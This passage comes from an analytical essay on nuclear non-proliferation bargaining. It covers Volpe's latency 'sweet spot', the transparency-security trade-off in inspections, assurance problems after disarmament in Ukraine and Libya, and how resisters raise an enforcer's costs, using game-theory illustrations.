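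Spaniel (2019) notes in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* that more than five times as many states could have built nuclear weapons as have done so, and he credits agreements for the gap. But the count alone doesn't show that agreements are the reason, because many of those states never asked for payment. Some never wanted the bomb, and others feared sanctions or the loss of an ally.

### Too little latency and too much

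In Spaniel's model, a rising state can always make its threat believable by building. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe of the Naval Postgraduate School studies governments whose threats often failed. Such a government has to convince its target both that it will build if refused and that it will stop if paid. A state with little latency cannot make the threat believable, because nobody fears a state that is decades from making plutonium. The promise to stop becomes hard to believe when a state has a great deal of latency, because by then a large programme has powerful managers and supporters at home, leaders may have lost control of parts of it, and the other side may not offer enough to make dismantling it worthwhile.

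Volpe calls the range between these extremes a sweet spot. A state enters it once it has all the pieces needed to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, typically with a pilot plant running and a larger one under construction. The state leaves it once it starts producing at a large plant.

Volpe counted 19 attempts to trade nuclear restraint for concessions from the United States or the Soviet Union between 1956 and 2015. He included a case only if the government tied its threat, open or implied, to a clear demand. He judged that six succeeded, two partly succeeded and 11 failed. He then studied four countries whose latency had changed between attempts, so that he could compare each country with its own past. Two were American allies that built civilian programmes openly, and two were adversaries caught hiding facilities.

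| Country | Relationship with Washington | Attempts and outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ally | 1957–60 failed; 1964–70 succeeded |
| West Germany | Ally | 1961–63 failed; 1963–66 partly succeeded; 1966–69 succeeded |
| North Korea | Adversary | 1991–94 succeeded; 2002–08 failed |
| Iran | Adversary | 2003–05 partly succeeded; 2009–10 failed; 2013–15 succeeded |

Volpe found that Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran all did best when their programmes were moderately advanced. Japan and West Germany got little while their programmes were young. North Korea and Iran could still alarm Washington with more advanced programmes, but found it harder to reverse course. Iran's success in 2013–15 fits the theory poorly, because by then it was enriching uranium on a large scale. In his dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) allowed for this by arguing that an advanced state can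 still reassure its target if it accepts large sacrifices up front for modest rewards. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

Ten attempts by four countries are also too few to rule out other causes. The allied successes of the 1960s all came while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the NPT or collecting signatures for it. West Germany and Japan had more latency by then, but they could also bargain by withholding their signatures.

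### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, which allowed it to join NATO. The promise did not rule out buying them or making them elsewhere. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and Franz Josef Strauss, his defence minister from 1956, wanted at least shared control of such weapons. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* traces these ambitions to fear of the Soviet Union, anxiety about status and the country's dependence on its allies. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany secretly planned joint nuclear work with France and Italy, which Charles de Gaulle cancelled after he returned to power.

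During the crisis over Berlin, West German officials tried to exploit the superpowers' fear of a German bomb. They made their threats in private talks and by implication. Volpe judges this first attempt a failure, since West Germany was still far from making fissile material.

The United States answered with both offers and pressure. It proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear-missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, which would give West Germans a part in nuclear defence while the Americans kept a veto over firing. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with France, and American officials, who feared a Franco-German bloc with its own weapons, objected strongly. The West German parliament then added a preamble reaffirming the country's ties to the United States and NATO. In August West Germany signed the partial test ban, although it feared that East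 Germany's signature would help that state win recognition.

The American troops protecting West Germany were Washington's strongest means of pressure. Washington expected Bonn to offset their cost by buying American arms. In September 1966, while senators were calling for troop cuts, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard went to Washington to ask for relief from these payments. President Lyndon Johnson gave him little, and Erhard's already weak government collapsed within weeks. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy has argued that the threat to withdraw military protection kept West Germany from getting the bomb. In the illustration, if losing an ally's protection raised the cost of building from 0.5 to 1, the price of restraint would fall from 0.44 to 0.39.

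West Germany never got its share in the fleet. The Soviet Union would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it, and Johnson had stopped pressing for it by the end of 1964. In December 1966 NATO instead set up the Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a regular seat in nuclear strategy discussions but no control over any weapon. The Soviet Union in turn tolerated the existing arrangement, under which American warheads stayed in Europe for allied forces to use in wartime. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this compromise as successful cooperation between the superpowers that led to the NPT.

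By then West Germany was building a pilot plant at Karlsruhe to separate plutonium and developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. The government that took office in December 1966 bargained over the NPT's terms. It wanted protection for its nuclear industry, and inspections run through the European Community's nuclear agency rather than by the IAEA alone. It also joined Italy in opposing a treaty of unlimited duration. The initial term of 25 years, which allowed Egypt to bargain over the treaty's extension in 1995, resulted from these objections. West Germany signed in November 1969 and ratified in 1975.

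Volpe counts the bargaining of 1966–69 as a success, and Bonn did get most of what it asked for in those years. But its demands had shrunk from a share in nuclear weapons to a say in nuclear planning and good terms for its industry. The treaty also meant little to Moscow without West Germany, so Bonn would have had leverage over the text even with a smaller programme.

### Japan

Japan wanted Okinawa back from the United States, which had held the island since 1945, kept nuclear weapons there and used its bases for the war in Vietnam. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi said in 1957 that the constitution did not forbid defensive nuclear weapons, but Japan's nuclear industry barely existed. Volpe lists Japan's attempt to bargain between 1957 and 1960 as a failure.

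China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Two months later Japan's new prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if others had them. In January 1965 President Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear attack. Sato's government went on to build up a civilian industry that could one day supply plutonium. It did not threaten to make a bomb, but according to Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017), officials did threaten to keep the civilian programme free of restrictions, which left Washington to infer that Japan might make one.

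Sato also made the promise of restraint more believable. In December 1967 he told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The policy was popular, and Volpe argues that governing coalitions came to depend on it to survive, which made it politically risky for any later government to reverse. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon agreed to return Okinawa in 1972 without nuclear weapons, although a secret understanding let the United States bring them back in an emergency. Japan signed the NPT in February 1970.

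The timing fits Volpe's account, but Washington had other reasons to give way. Okinawans were protesting against American rule, and from June 1970 either the United States or Japan could end their security treaty with a year's notice. American officials feared they would lose the bases if they kept the island. The nuclear question probably helped Sato in the negotiations but was not decisive.

Returning Okinawa was a one-time concession that Washington could not take back, so it would not by itself have given Japan a lasting reason for restraint. The continuing reward has been American protection. Japan also kept its ability to build nuclear weapons, and it now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

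### Does paying invite more threats?

One objection to paying a government not to build is that it will come back for more and others will copy it. Spaniel's model addresses the first part of this objection. Continued payments are part of the original bargain for as long as the state can build, because a one-off payment cannot buy lasting restraint. If the rival paid a lump sum and went back to offering 0.3, the rising state would keep the money and start building. The payments are also limited. In the illustration, the rival would rather face the bomb than pay more than 0.48 a period, so no threat to build could extract more than that.

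The model has only two states, so it leaves out the governments that are watching. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2011) uses another model to test whether a state would build simply in order to be paid. It assumes that a state arms in secret and that its opponent does not know how much it wants the bomb. The opponent can attack the state or offer payment for disarming under inspection. If everyone expected the state to arm and then sell its weapons, it would do better to save the cost of arming and accept the payment anyway. But if the opponent knew that the state had not armed, it would have nothing to buy and would make no offer. Arming for certain in order to be paid is therefore never a stable strategy. The opponent makes offers when it is unsure whether the state has armed, so it may sometimes pay a state that has built nothing.

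The historical record gives some support to both sides. Nuclear plants are expensive, and Volpe finds that governments seldom build them only to extract payment. They usually start for energy or security and notice the leverage later. He lists eight attempts to use that leverage before 1974, four from then until 1991 and seven after that, a slow rate given how many countries could have tried. But North Korea and Iran made five of the last seven attempts. North Korea won a deal in 1994, the Agreed Framework, and was making demands again by 2002. This sequence fits both the objectors' view that it was repeated blackmail and the explanation Spaniel's model suggests, that the payments had failed to keep pace with the programme's value.

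Refusing to pay has not clearly worked better. *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon's doctoral dissertation (2010), compared rewards with sanctions in North Korea, South Korea and Libya. It found that rewards succeeded in all three cases, but sanctions succeeded only in South Korea, an ally that depended on American protection. Threats and sanctions against the two adversaries led to escalation. The finding is tentative because it rests on three cases and counts the short-lived Agreed Framework as a success.

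The timing of an offer affects both its price and the risk of encouraging imitators. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) advises Washington to pay allies before they build enrichment or reprocessing plants, because mature programmes such as those of Japan and South Korea are too expensive to buy out. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed to forgo both technologies in return for American nuclear cooperation. Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted similar terms, since they could buy reactors from France or Russia, which asked for less in return. Volpe concedes that early payment carries a high risk of moral hazard, because it rewards governments for showing an interest in the technology. A payer that waits can better tell which threats are serious, but has to pay more.

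### Why the deals still fail

If there is a deal that suits both sides, a state that builds the weapon has passed up a better outcome. Spaniel argues in Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation* that to explain why a state built the weapon, we must explain why bargaining failed.

Secrecy is one reason. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk by Spaniel, explains that a payer unsure of a state's abilities or past work may sensibly make an offer that risks a bomb. Suppose the rival in the illustration does not know whether building would cost the other state 0.5, making the threat real, or 2, making it a bluff. Paying 0.44 is worth 5.56 to the rival in either case. Paying nothing is worth 7 if the threat is a bluff and 5.20 if it is real. The rival should therefore pay only if it is at least 80% sure that the threat is real. If it is 70% sure, it will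 refuse, with a 70% chance of facing a bomb that both sides would have paid to avoid.

Secret work also weakens the threat of attack, which otherwise deters building without any need for concessions. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) multiply the gain from arming by the chance of escaping notice and compare the result with the cost. In the illustration, the gain is 1.8 and the cost is 0.5. If discovery would bring an attack that wiped out the gain, building in secret would still be worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping notice was above 28%. Governments caught with hidden plants are also poor partners for a deal, because they wanted the bomb from the start.

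A state may also expect to lose its ability to build, whether through an attack, tighter controls on equipment or the terms of the deal itself. The payer cannot credibly promise to keep paying once that happens. Theorists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would suit both sides today fails because one side cannot bind itself for the future. Suppose the rising state's chance to build will vanish after this period, and its share will then fall back to 0.3. It gets this period's share either way, plus 2.7 if it holds back or 4.0 if it builds. No offer this period can close that gap, even one that gives it everything in dispute.

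Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, applies this argument to the Soviet bomb of 1949. In his account, the United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to launch a *preventive attack*, one meant to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon later, and Moscow built the bomb while it could because it expected that this might change. His explanation is hard to distinguish from simpler ones, because Stalin ordered an all-out effort within weeks of Hiroshima and would probably have wanted the bomb whatever he expected Washington to do.

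A change of government on the paying side creates the same problem, even when the leaders who made the deal are sincere. Soon after Iran made its nuclear deal, the American commentator David Frum proposed that the next president demand better terms once Iran had given up much of its old programme and was at its most vulnerable. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *On Credibility* (2015) criticised this proposal. President Donald Trump abandoned the deal in 2018.

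Such fears can raise the payment a state needs. In the same illustration, suppose a state dismantles its programme in return for payment, and in each later period there is a 10% chance that a new government will stop paying for good. The state would now need about 0.60 a period instead of 0.44. If the chance were above roughly 20%, the state would need so much that its rival would do better to let it build the bomb. A state that can rebuild quickly would need only about 0.46 at a 10% chance. It therefore has good reason to keep some of its ability to build, which is what the rival is paying it to give up.

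## Refusing inspection and doubting promises of safety

A government may refuse a restriction because it fears that foreign inspectors will learn secrets that would help an enemy attack it. It may also fear that once it gives up a weapon, or the means to build one, a stronger state will attack it or let someone else attack it. Either fear can prevent a deal that would leave both sides better off, even if neither intends to cheat.

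### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is so expensive. A state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but the inspectors then see other things too. For example, someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how soldiers guard it. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency-security trade-off*.

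Their model has two states, one of which could secretly build a weapon. If the other found out, it could attack or build up its own forces, at a cost to both. A deal between them has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: the chance of catching a secret programme must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- Security: inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

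If τ is the chance of catching a secret programme in any one period, the first requirement sets a minimum and the second a maximum, so inspection can work only in the range

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The range is empty when the least inspection that would deter cheating already reveals more than the inspected state can safely show. Written out, the two requirements are

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

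1 − k + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The first line compares what a cheater risks losing, on the left, with what it hopes to gain. The second line adds together what the inspecting state could get by attacking while the other is open to inspection and what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the sum exceeds the total value of the benefits in dispute, no division of them can satisfy both states. The numbers below are only illustrative.

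| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor | 0.9, so all the benefits together are worth 10 |
| k | Cost of one period of secret work | 0.3 |
| λ | Chance that one period of work produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| N | What the inspected state can expect once armed | 8 |
| V | What it can expect from a conflict if it has kept inspectors out | 3 |
| P | What it can expect from a conflict if it has let them in | 3, less the value of the secrets revealed |
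| W | What the inspecting state can expect from a conflict after inspecting | 6, plus the value of the secrets revealed |
| S | What the two sides save by avoiding a conflict | 1 |

Suppose the inspecting state's own spies and satellites would catch a secret programme 20% of the time. Inspectors can raise that chance, but each inspection that does so may also reveal the inspected state's military secrets.

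| Value in a conflict of the secrets revealed by each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 64% | 87% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 71% | 53% | No |

The minimum rises with the value of the secrets because a state that expects to do better in a war will offer its rival a smaller reward for restraint. If inspection revealed no other secrets, the two states could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If spies and satellites could reach 58% on their own, the states could make a deal without inspectors.

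Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods need closer inspection. The danger of inspection to a state depends on what else inspectors would see. A ban on making plutonium requires visits to a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning plutonium into bombs could require visits to any military base. The danger is also greater for a secretive government than for one whose press already reports most of what an inspector would notice.

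### Iraq, 1990–2003

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions imposed after the invasion would stay until it complied. The IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, sent inspectors. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, notes that the Council placed the burden of proof on Iraq.

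In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved the destruction. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, although its president, Saddam Hussein, meant to revive them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraqi officials went on blocking inspectors. American officials took this as proof that Iraq still had something to hide, and in March 2003 the United States invaded. It found no stockpiles and no active programmes.

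Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction as the result of a trade-off between reassuring Washington and protecting Saddam. Only very intrusive inspection could have satisfied Washington, because Iraq still had the scientists to rebuild its weapons quickly and had hidden much of its earlier work from American intelligence. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. The CIA placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. To be thorough, the inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces and question the Special Security Organization, which both hid the weapons work and guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

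Another explanation is that Saddam lost hope of relief from sanctions. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) is about why threats against nuclear programmes fail. Its chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, uses Saddam's recordings of meetings with his advisers. The recordings show officials trying to admit only what they thought the inspectors already knew, because they feared that any new admission would bring more punishment. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received nothing in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, wrongly hoping that the Council would lift sanctions.

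In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to the inspectors. Iraq then released a large store of documents, which officials had hidden on Kamil's chicken farm. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time the documents convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled liar, and Iraq got no relief from sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it let inspectors in. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that disarmament alone should end the sanctions. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998.

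The two explanations fit together, since a ruler who expects no reward for opening his palaces has even less reason to accept the danger. Coe and Vaynman's stronger claim, that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted any inspection and avoided the war, is doubtful. Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy in October 1998, and no inspection report could have met that demand. A third explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. He said something like this to an American interrogator after his capture, but neither Coe and Vaynman nor Pauly finds support for it in the evidence from his years in power.

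### Warships, armies and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. But a government could quickly turn airliners into bombers and call up trained civilians as soldiers. Inspection could have detected this, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany after 1919.

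Britain refused to accept inspection at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. In 1925 it had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would stop relying on this promise if they saw how little Britain had. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were. Equal treatment was another obstacle. Germany demanded it, France would not grant it without firmer guarantees, and Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament talks in 1933.

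Coe and Vaynman also compare two pairs of negotiations from the Cold War.

| Talks | Outcome | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on long-range missiles, 1964 | Failed | Satellites could not yet check compliance, and Moscow refused inspectors |
| Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), 1969–72 | Agreement without inspectors | Satellites had improved enough |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Failed | Satellites could not track mobile launchers, and both sides feared inspection |
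| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Treaty with inspectors | A new method revealed fewer secrets |

SALT I succeeded partly because satellites had improved and partly because American analysts could easily tell many Soviet missiles apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, but by 1971 it kept many of its missiles in silos.

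In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. The later treaty limited factory monitoring to one plant on each side, where a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy mostly covered up waste and incompetence. These changes may explain less of the Soviet shift on inspection than they seem to. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on arms, and he may have judged inspection safe because he already wanted a treaty.

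The arms races in the three settings, including Iraq, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer from this that the trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. But that figure counts all the spending in these arms races, and the trade-off may have caused only part of it.

A neutral inspector could in theory avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But a government might not trust one, given that the CIA infiltrated UNSCOM.

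### Technologies with civilian uses

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much harder to control than others. One reason is that military and civilian versions may look alike, so inspectors have to look more closely. Another is that the technology may be used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspecting it exposes more secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
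|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships, tanks and combat aircraft: treaties with restricted inspection or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: a treaty with close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

A nuclear fuel plant can supply a power station or a bomb, so someone has to inspect it. But inspections reveal little about a country's army or navy. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspection would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

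In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from armed ones. This became harder during the 1970s, as satellites took on many more tasks and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Reagan administration said that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too much.

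A technology can be controlled even if it has many uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors into ordinary chemical plants, under rules the industry had pressed for to protect trade secrets. Poison gas had only a narrow role in most armies by the time of the treaty, so governments were risking commercial secrets more than military ones. Biotechnology is harder to control, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

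### Ukraine and Libya after they disarmed

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with many short-range ones. Russia had removed the short-range warheads by mid-1992. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the rest to Russia in return for reactor fuel, and the United States helped pay for dismantling the missiles. Ukraine joined the NPT that December. In a memorandum signed in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted binding guarantees, but the Americans offered "assurances", a word they chose because it did not commit them to fight.

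The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine for Russia in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons but did not enter the war, which they had never promised to do. This was a commitment problem, because Ukraine had given up the warheads permanently and nobody could make Russia keep its promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

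Libya, which had pursued a bomb for decades, gave up less. It began secret talks about its weapons with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. The invasion got the attention of its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, but also frightened him. According to his son, he suspected that the West would disarm him and then offer nothing. When American troops captured Saddam on 13 December, Qaddafi hesitated again, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had to reassure him by telephone. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

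Qaddafi got much of what the United States and Britain had offered. By mid-2006 the United States had lifted most sanctions, restored diplomatic relations and taken Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism. Britain promised in writing not to use force against Libya. In 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians from his army. American, British and other aircraft then helped the rebels defeat him, and the rebels killed him in October.

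Other governments drew lessons from what happened to Ukraine and Libya. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the 2011 bombing that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make it easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. In 2017 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, concluded that the lesson of Libya and Ukraine was never to give up nuclear weapons. Days before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that his country might have to treat the 1994 bargain as in doubt. Bill Clinton, who had signed the memorandum as American president, said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up the weapons.

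### How much the two cases prove

Ukraine's warheads were less useful than their number suggests. Ukrainian troops guarded them, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had engineers who had built Soviet missiles and might in time have replaced the controls, but it had no plant to make or service warheads. The long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States, not a neighbour. Keeping the weapons would have made enemies of both Russia and the United States while Ukraine's economy was collapsing. Ukraine gave up a risky chance to build a working deterrent. That chance may still have been worth something by 2014, but nobody can know whether it would have kept Russia out.

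Libya was further from a bomb. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but by the end of 2002 it had only one working group of nine older machines, which it had tested without uranium gas. It did have plans for a warhead. The CIA had an informant inside Khan's network, so Libya could hardly have finished a bomb in secret. Qaddafi therefore probably would not have had a usable weapon by 2011 even if he had refused the deal.

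South Africa disarmed without being attacked. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs, began dismantling them in 1989 and joined the NPT in 1991. Pauly thinks the white government's wish to keep the bombs from a Black-majority successor is enough to explain why it disarmed. Others point to the end of the Cold War and the departure of Cuban troops from nearby Angola. Whichever explanation is right, South Africa's leaders no longer faced a strong foreign enemy whose promises they had to trust.

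Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up Soviet warheads and received the same assurances as Ukraine, and Russia has invaded neither. Of the four states that have given up nuclear weapons on their soil, only Ukraine was later invaded. Disarmament evidently does not make an attack likely in general. But little can be learned from four cases about states with powerful enemies, which are the most likely to refuse to disarm.

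The lessons governments say they learned may also be excuses. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, five years before Qaddafi fell, so his fall cannot have caused its nuclear programme, though it may have hardened the country's refusal to disarm. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, four years after his death. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, uses this to argue that an enforcer can overcome a record of broken promises if it takes enough care over new ones.

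### Why strong states struggle to give assurances

A threat meant to change a state's behaviour also implies a promise not to carry it out if the state gives way. Pauly argues that an enforcer's power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, because little can stop a very strong state from attacking a weaker one that has already complied. He calls this the *assurance dilemma*. Depending on how scholars count, American threats have succeeded 18% to 31% of the time. These rates don't prove his argument, because states that would give way easily often do so before anyone threatens them openly. His four case studies are better evidence, although all concern nuclear programmes.

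A strong state may also punish a target that has given way, even if it never planned to, when it uses the same punishment to back several demands. South African leaders refused to join the NPT in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. With Libya, by contrast, the Security Council tied UN sanctions to the surrender of two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, while the United States tied its own sanctions to Libya's weapons. Libya handed over the suspects in 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions.

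People outside the talks may also be able to punish the target, whatever the negotiators promise. The White House kept the Libyan talks secret from John Bolton, an American official known for his hard line, and from Israel, which had the aircraft to attack on its own.

Finally, a confession may reveal so much that the enforcer changes its mind, as happened to Iraq in 1995. In October 2003 the CIA and British intelligence intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. According to Qaddafi's son, this persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. Libya let inspectors in within two weeks.

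These methods persuaded Qaddafi to accept the risk, but they could not bind the governments that bombed his forces eight years later. A weaker enforcer might have had no choice but to keep its word. The United States could have bound itself only by giving up some of its freedom to act, for example by putting a promise into a treaty or leaving the other side some means of retaliation. Iran, which has been demanding guarantees against renewed war, faces the same difficulty with any promise from Washington.

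## Making enforcement too costly

A government that does not trust an enforcer's promises can try to keep the enforcer from acting. In January 1961, during talks over inspections for a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that catching a violator achieves nothing unless someone responds. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes the article's central warning that detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

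Iklé doubted that most reactions to a violation would hurt enough to deter cheating. The world soon forgets a violation, and the injured government may not want to risk its other policies over something it can no longer undo. It may just resume whatever the treaty had banned, which leaves the violator no worse off than if there had been no treaty. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 10 and getting caught carries no penalty. Cheating is then worthwhile even if the chance of detection is 90%. A penalty of just over 1.1 would remove the incentive at 90%, but at 50% the penalty would have to exceed 10. Iklé therefore wanted governments to show that they would respond to cheating by spending more on arms than before the treaty, even at the risk of a faster arms race.

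Roberts adds that a violation seldom threatens every member of a treaty equally. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. American leaders have sometimes kept quiet about a violation when they thought it was too late to stop the programme and feared that other countries would copy it.

### The enforcer's choice

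Suppose an enforcer is deciding whether to attack a banned weapons programme. Attacking is better than doing nothing if

pV > c + qH

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration | Attack stops paying if the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that force ends the programme | 0.5 | Falls to 0.4 |
| V | Value to the enforcer of ending it | 100 | Falls to 80 |
| c | Direct cost of the attack | 10 | Rises to 20 |
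| q | Chance of retaliation | 0.5 | Rises to about 0.67 |
| H | Harm that retaliation would do | 60 | Rises to 80 |

With these values the enforcer attacks, because it expects to gain 50 and lose 40. If the chance of retaliation rises to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 58 and the enforcer does not attack. The last column changes one term at a time, but a resister can change several at once. The same calculation applies to sanctions if c is the trade the enforcer gives up.

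Retaliation would also hurt the resister, so q can be low even when H is large. A weak state that answers a limited strike with all its weapons invites its own destruction. Its threat is most credible when its leaders think the attack is meant to overthrow them, because they then have little left to lose. An enforcer can lower q by keeping its strike small and saying so, but a small strike is also less likely to end the programme.

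### How resisters raise the cost

**Burying and dispersing.** Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981 depended on one large reactor, which Israel destroyed in a single raid. Iran later spread its programme over many sites and put an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Dispersal and burial lower p, and they raise c because the attacker needs more aircraft, heavier bombs or troops on the ground. Secrecy also lowers p.

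**Threatening what the enforcer values.** A resister that cannot strike the enforcer can threaten a neighbour's cities, or trade that the enforcer needs, as Iran did by closing the Strait of Hormuz. The threat works only to the extent that the enforcer cares about the victims.

**Finding a protector.** A powerful ally raises both q and H, and if it sits on the Security Council it can also veto sanctions. But protectors make demands too. Under American pressure, the Soviet Union made its offer of four power reactors to North Korea conditional on joining the NPT, which North Korea did in 1985 (Peh and Park 2026, *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*).

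**Advancing in small steps.** A delayed inspection or a few more centrifuges will seldom persuade an enforcer to abandon talks and go to war. In the illustration, attacking now brings a net gain of 10. If talks have a 30% chance of ending the programme without loss to the enforcer, waiting is worth at least 30, even if the enforcer knows that an attack will no longer be worthwhile once talks have failed. The enforcer therefore does better to wait, despite a 70% chance that the programme will continue.

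If getting the bomb raises H from 60 to 1,000, an attack is a mistake whenever the chance of retaliation is above 4%. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) write in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* that "No one can be forced to give up nuclear weapons." Ukraine came closest to being forced, but it never controlled the warheads on its territory. Nuclear states may also keep increasing the losses they could inflict. In *No Losers*, Perkovich writes that China's recent build-up fits a strategy to convince the United States that it cannot coerce China without unacceptable losses.

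### The interval before the bomb

A resister is in most danger after the enforcer has noticed its programme but before the resister has a weapon that could survive an attack. The enforcer has reason to attack during this period because it knows that attacking will soon be far more dangerous. The resister knows this too, so it has reason to hurry or to hide its work, and either one makes the enforcer more suspicious.

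A resister's first bomb does not fully protect it from attack, because an enforcer might hope to destroy one or two bombs on the ground. But the enforcer would have to be very sure of finding them. With H at 1,000, a one-in-twenty chance of missing a bomb that the resister would then use is too high to justify an attack.

Enforcers often do not act before a state gets nuclear weapons. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the next month. Israel, India and South Africa developed nuclear weapons without being attacked, helped by secrecy or by ambiguity about their intentions. North Korea could not hide its programme because international inspectors detected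 it early.

### North Korea and the threat to Seoul

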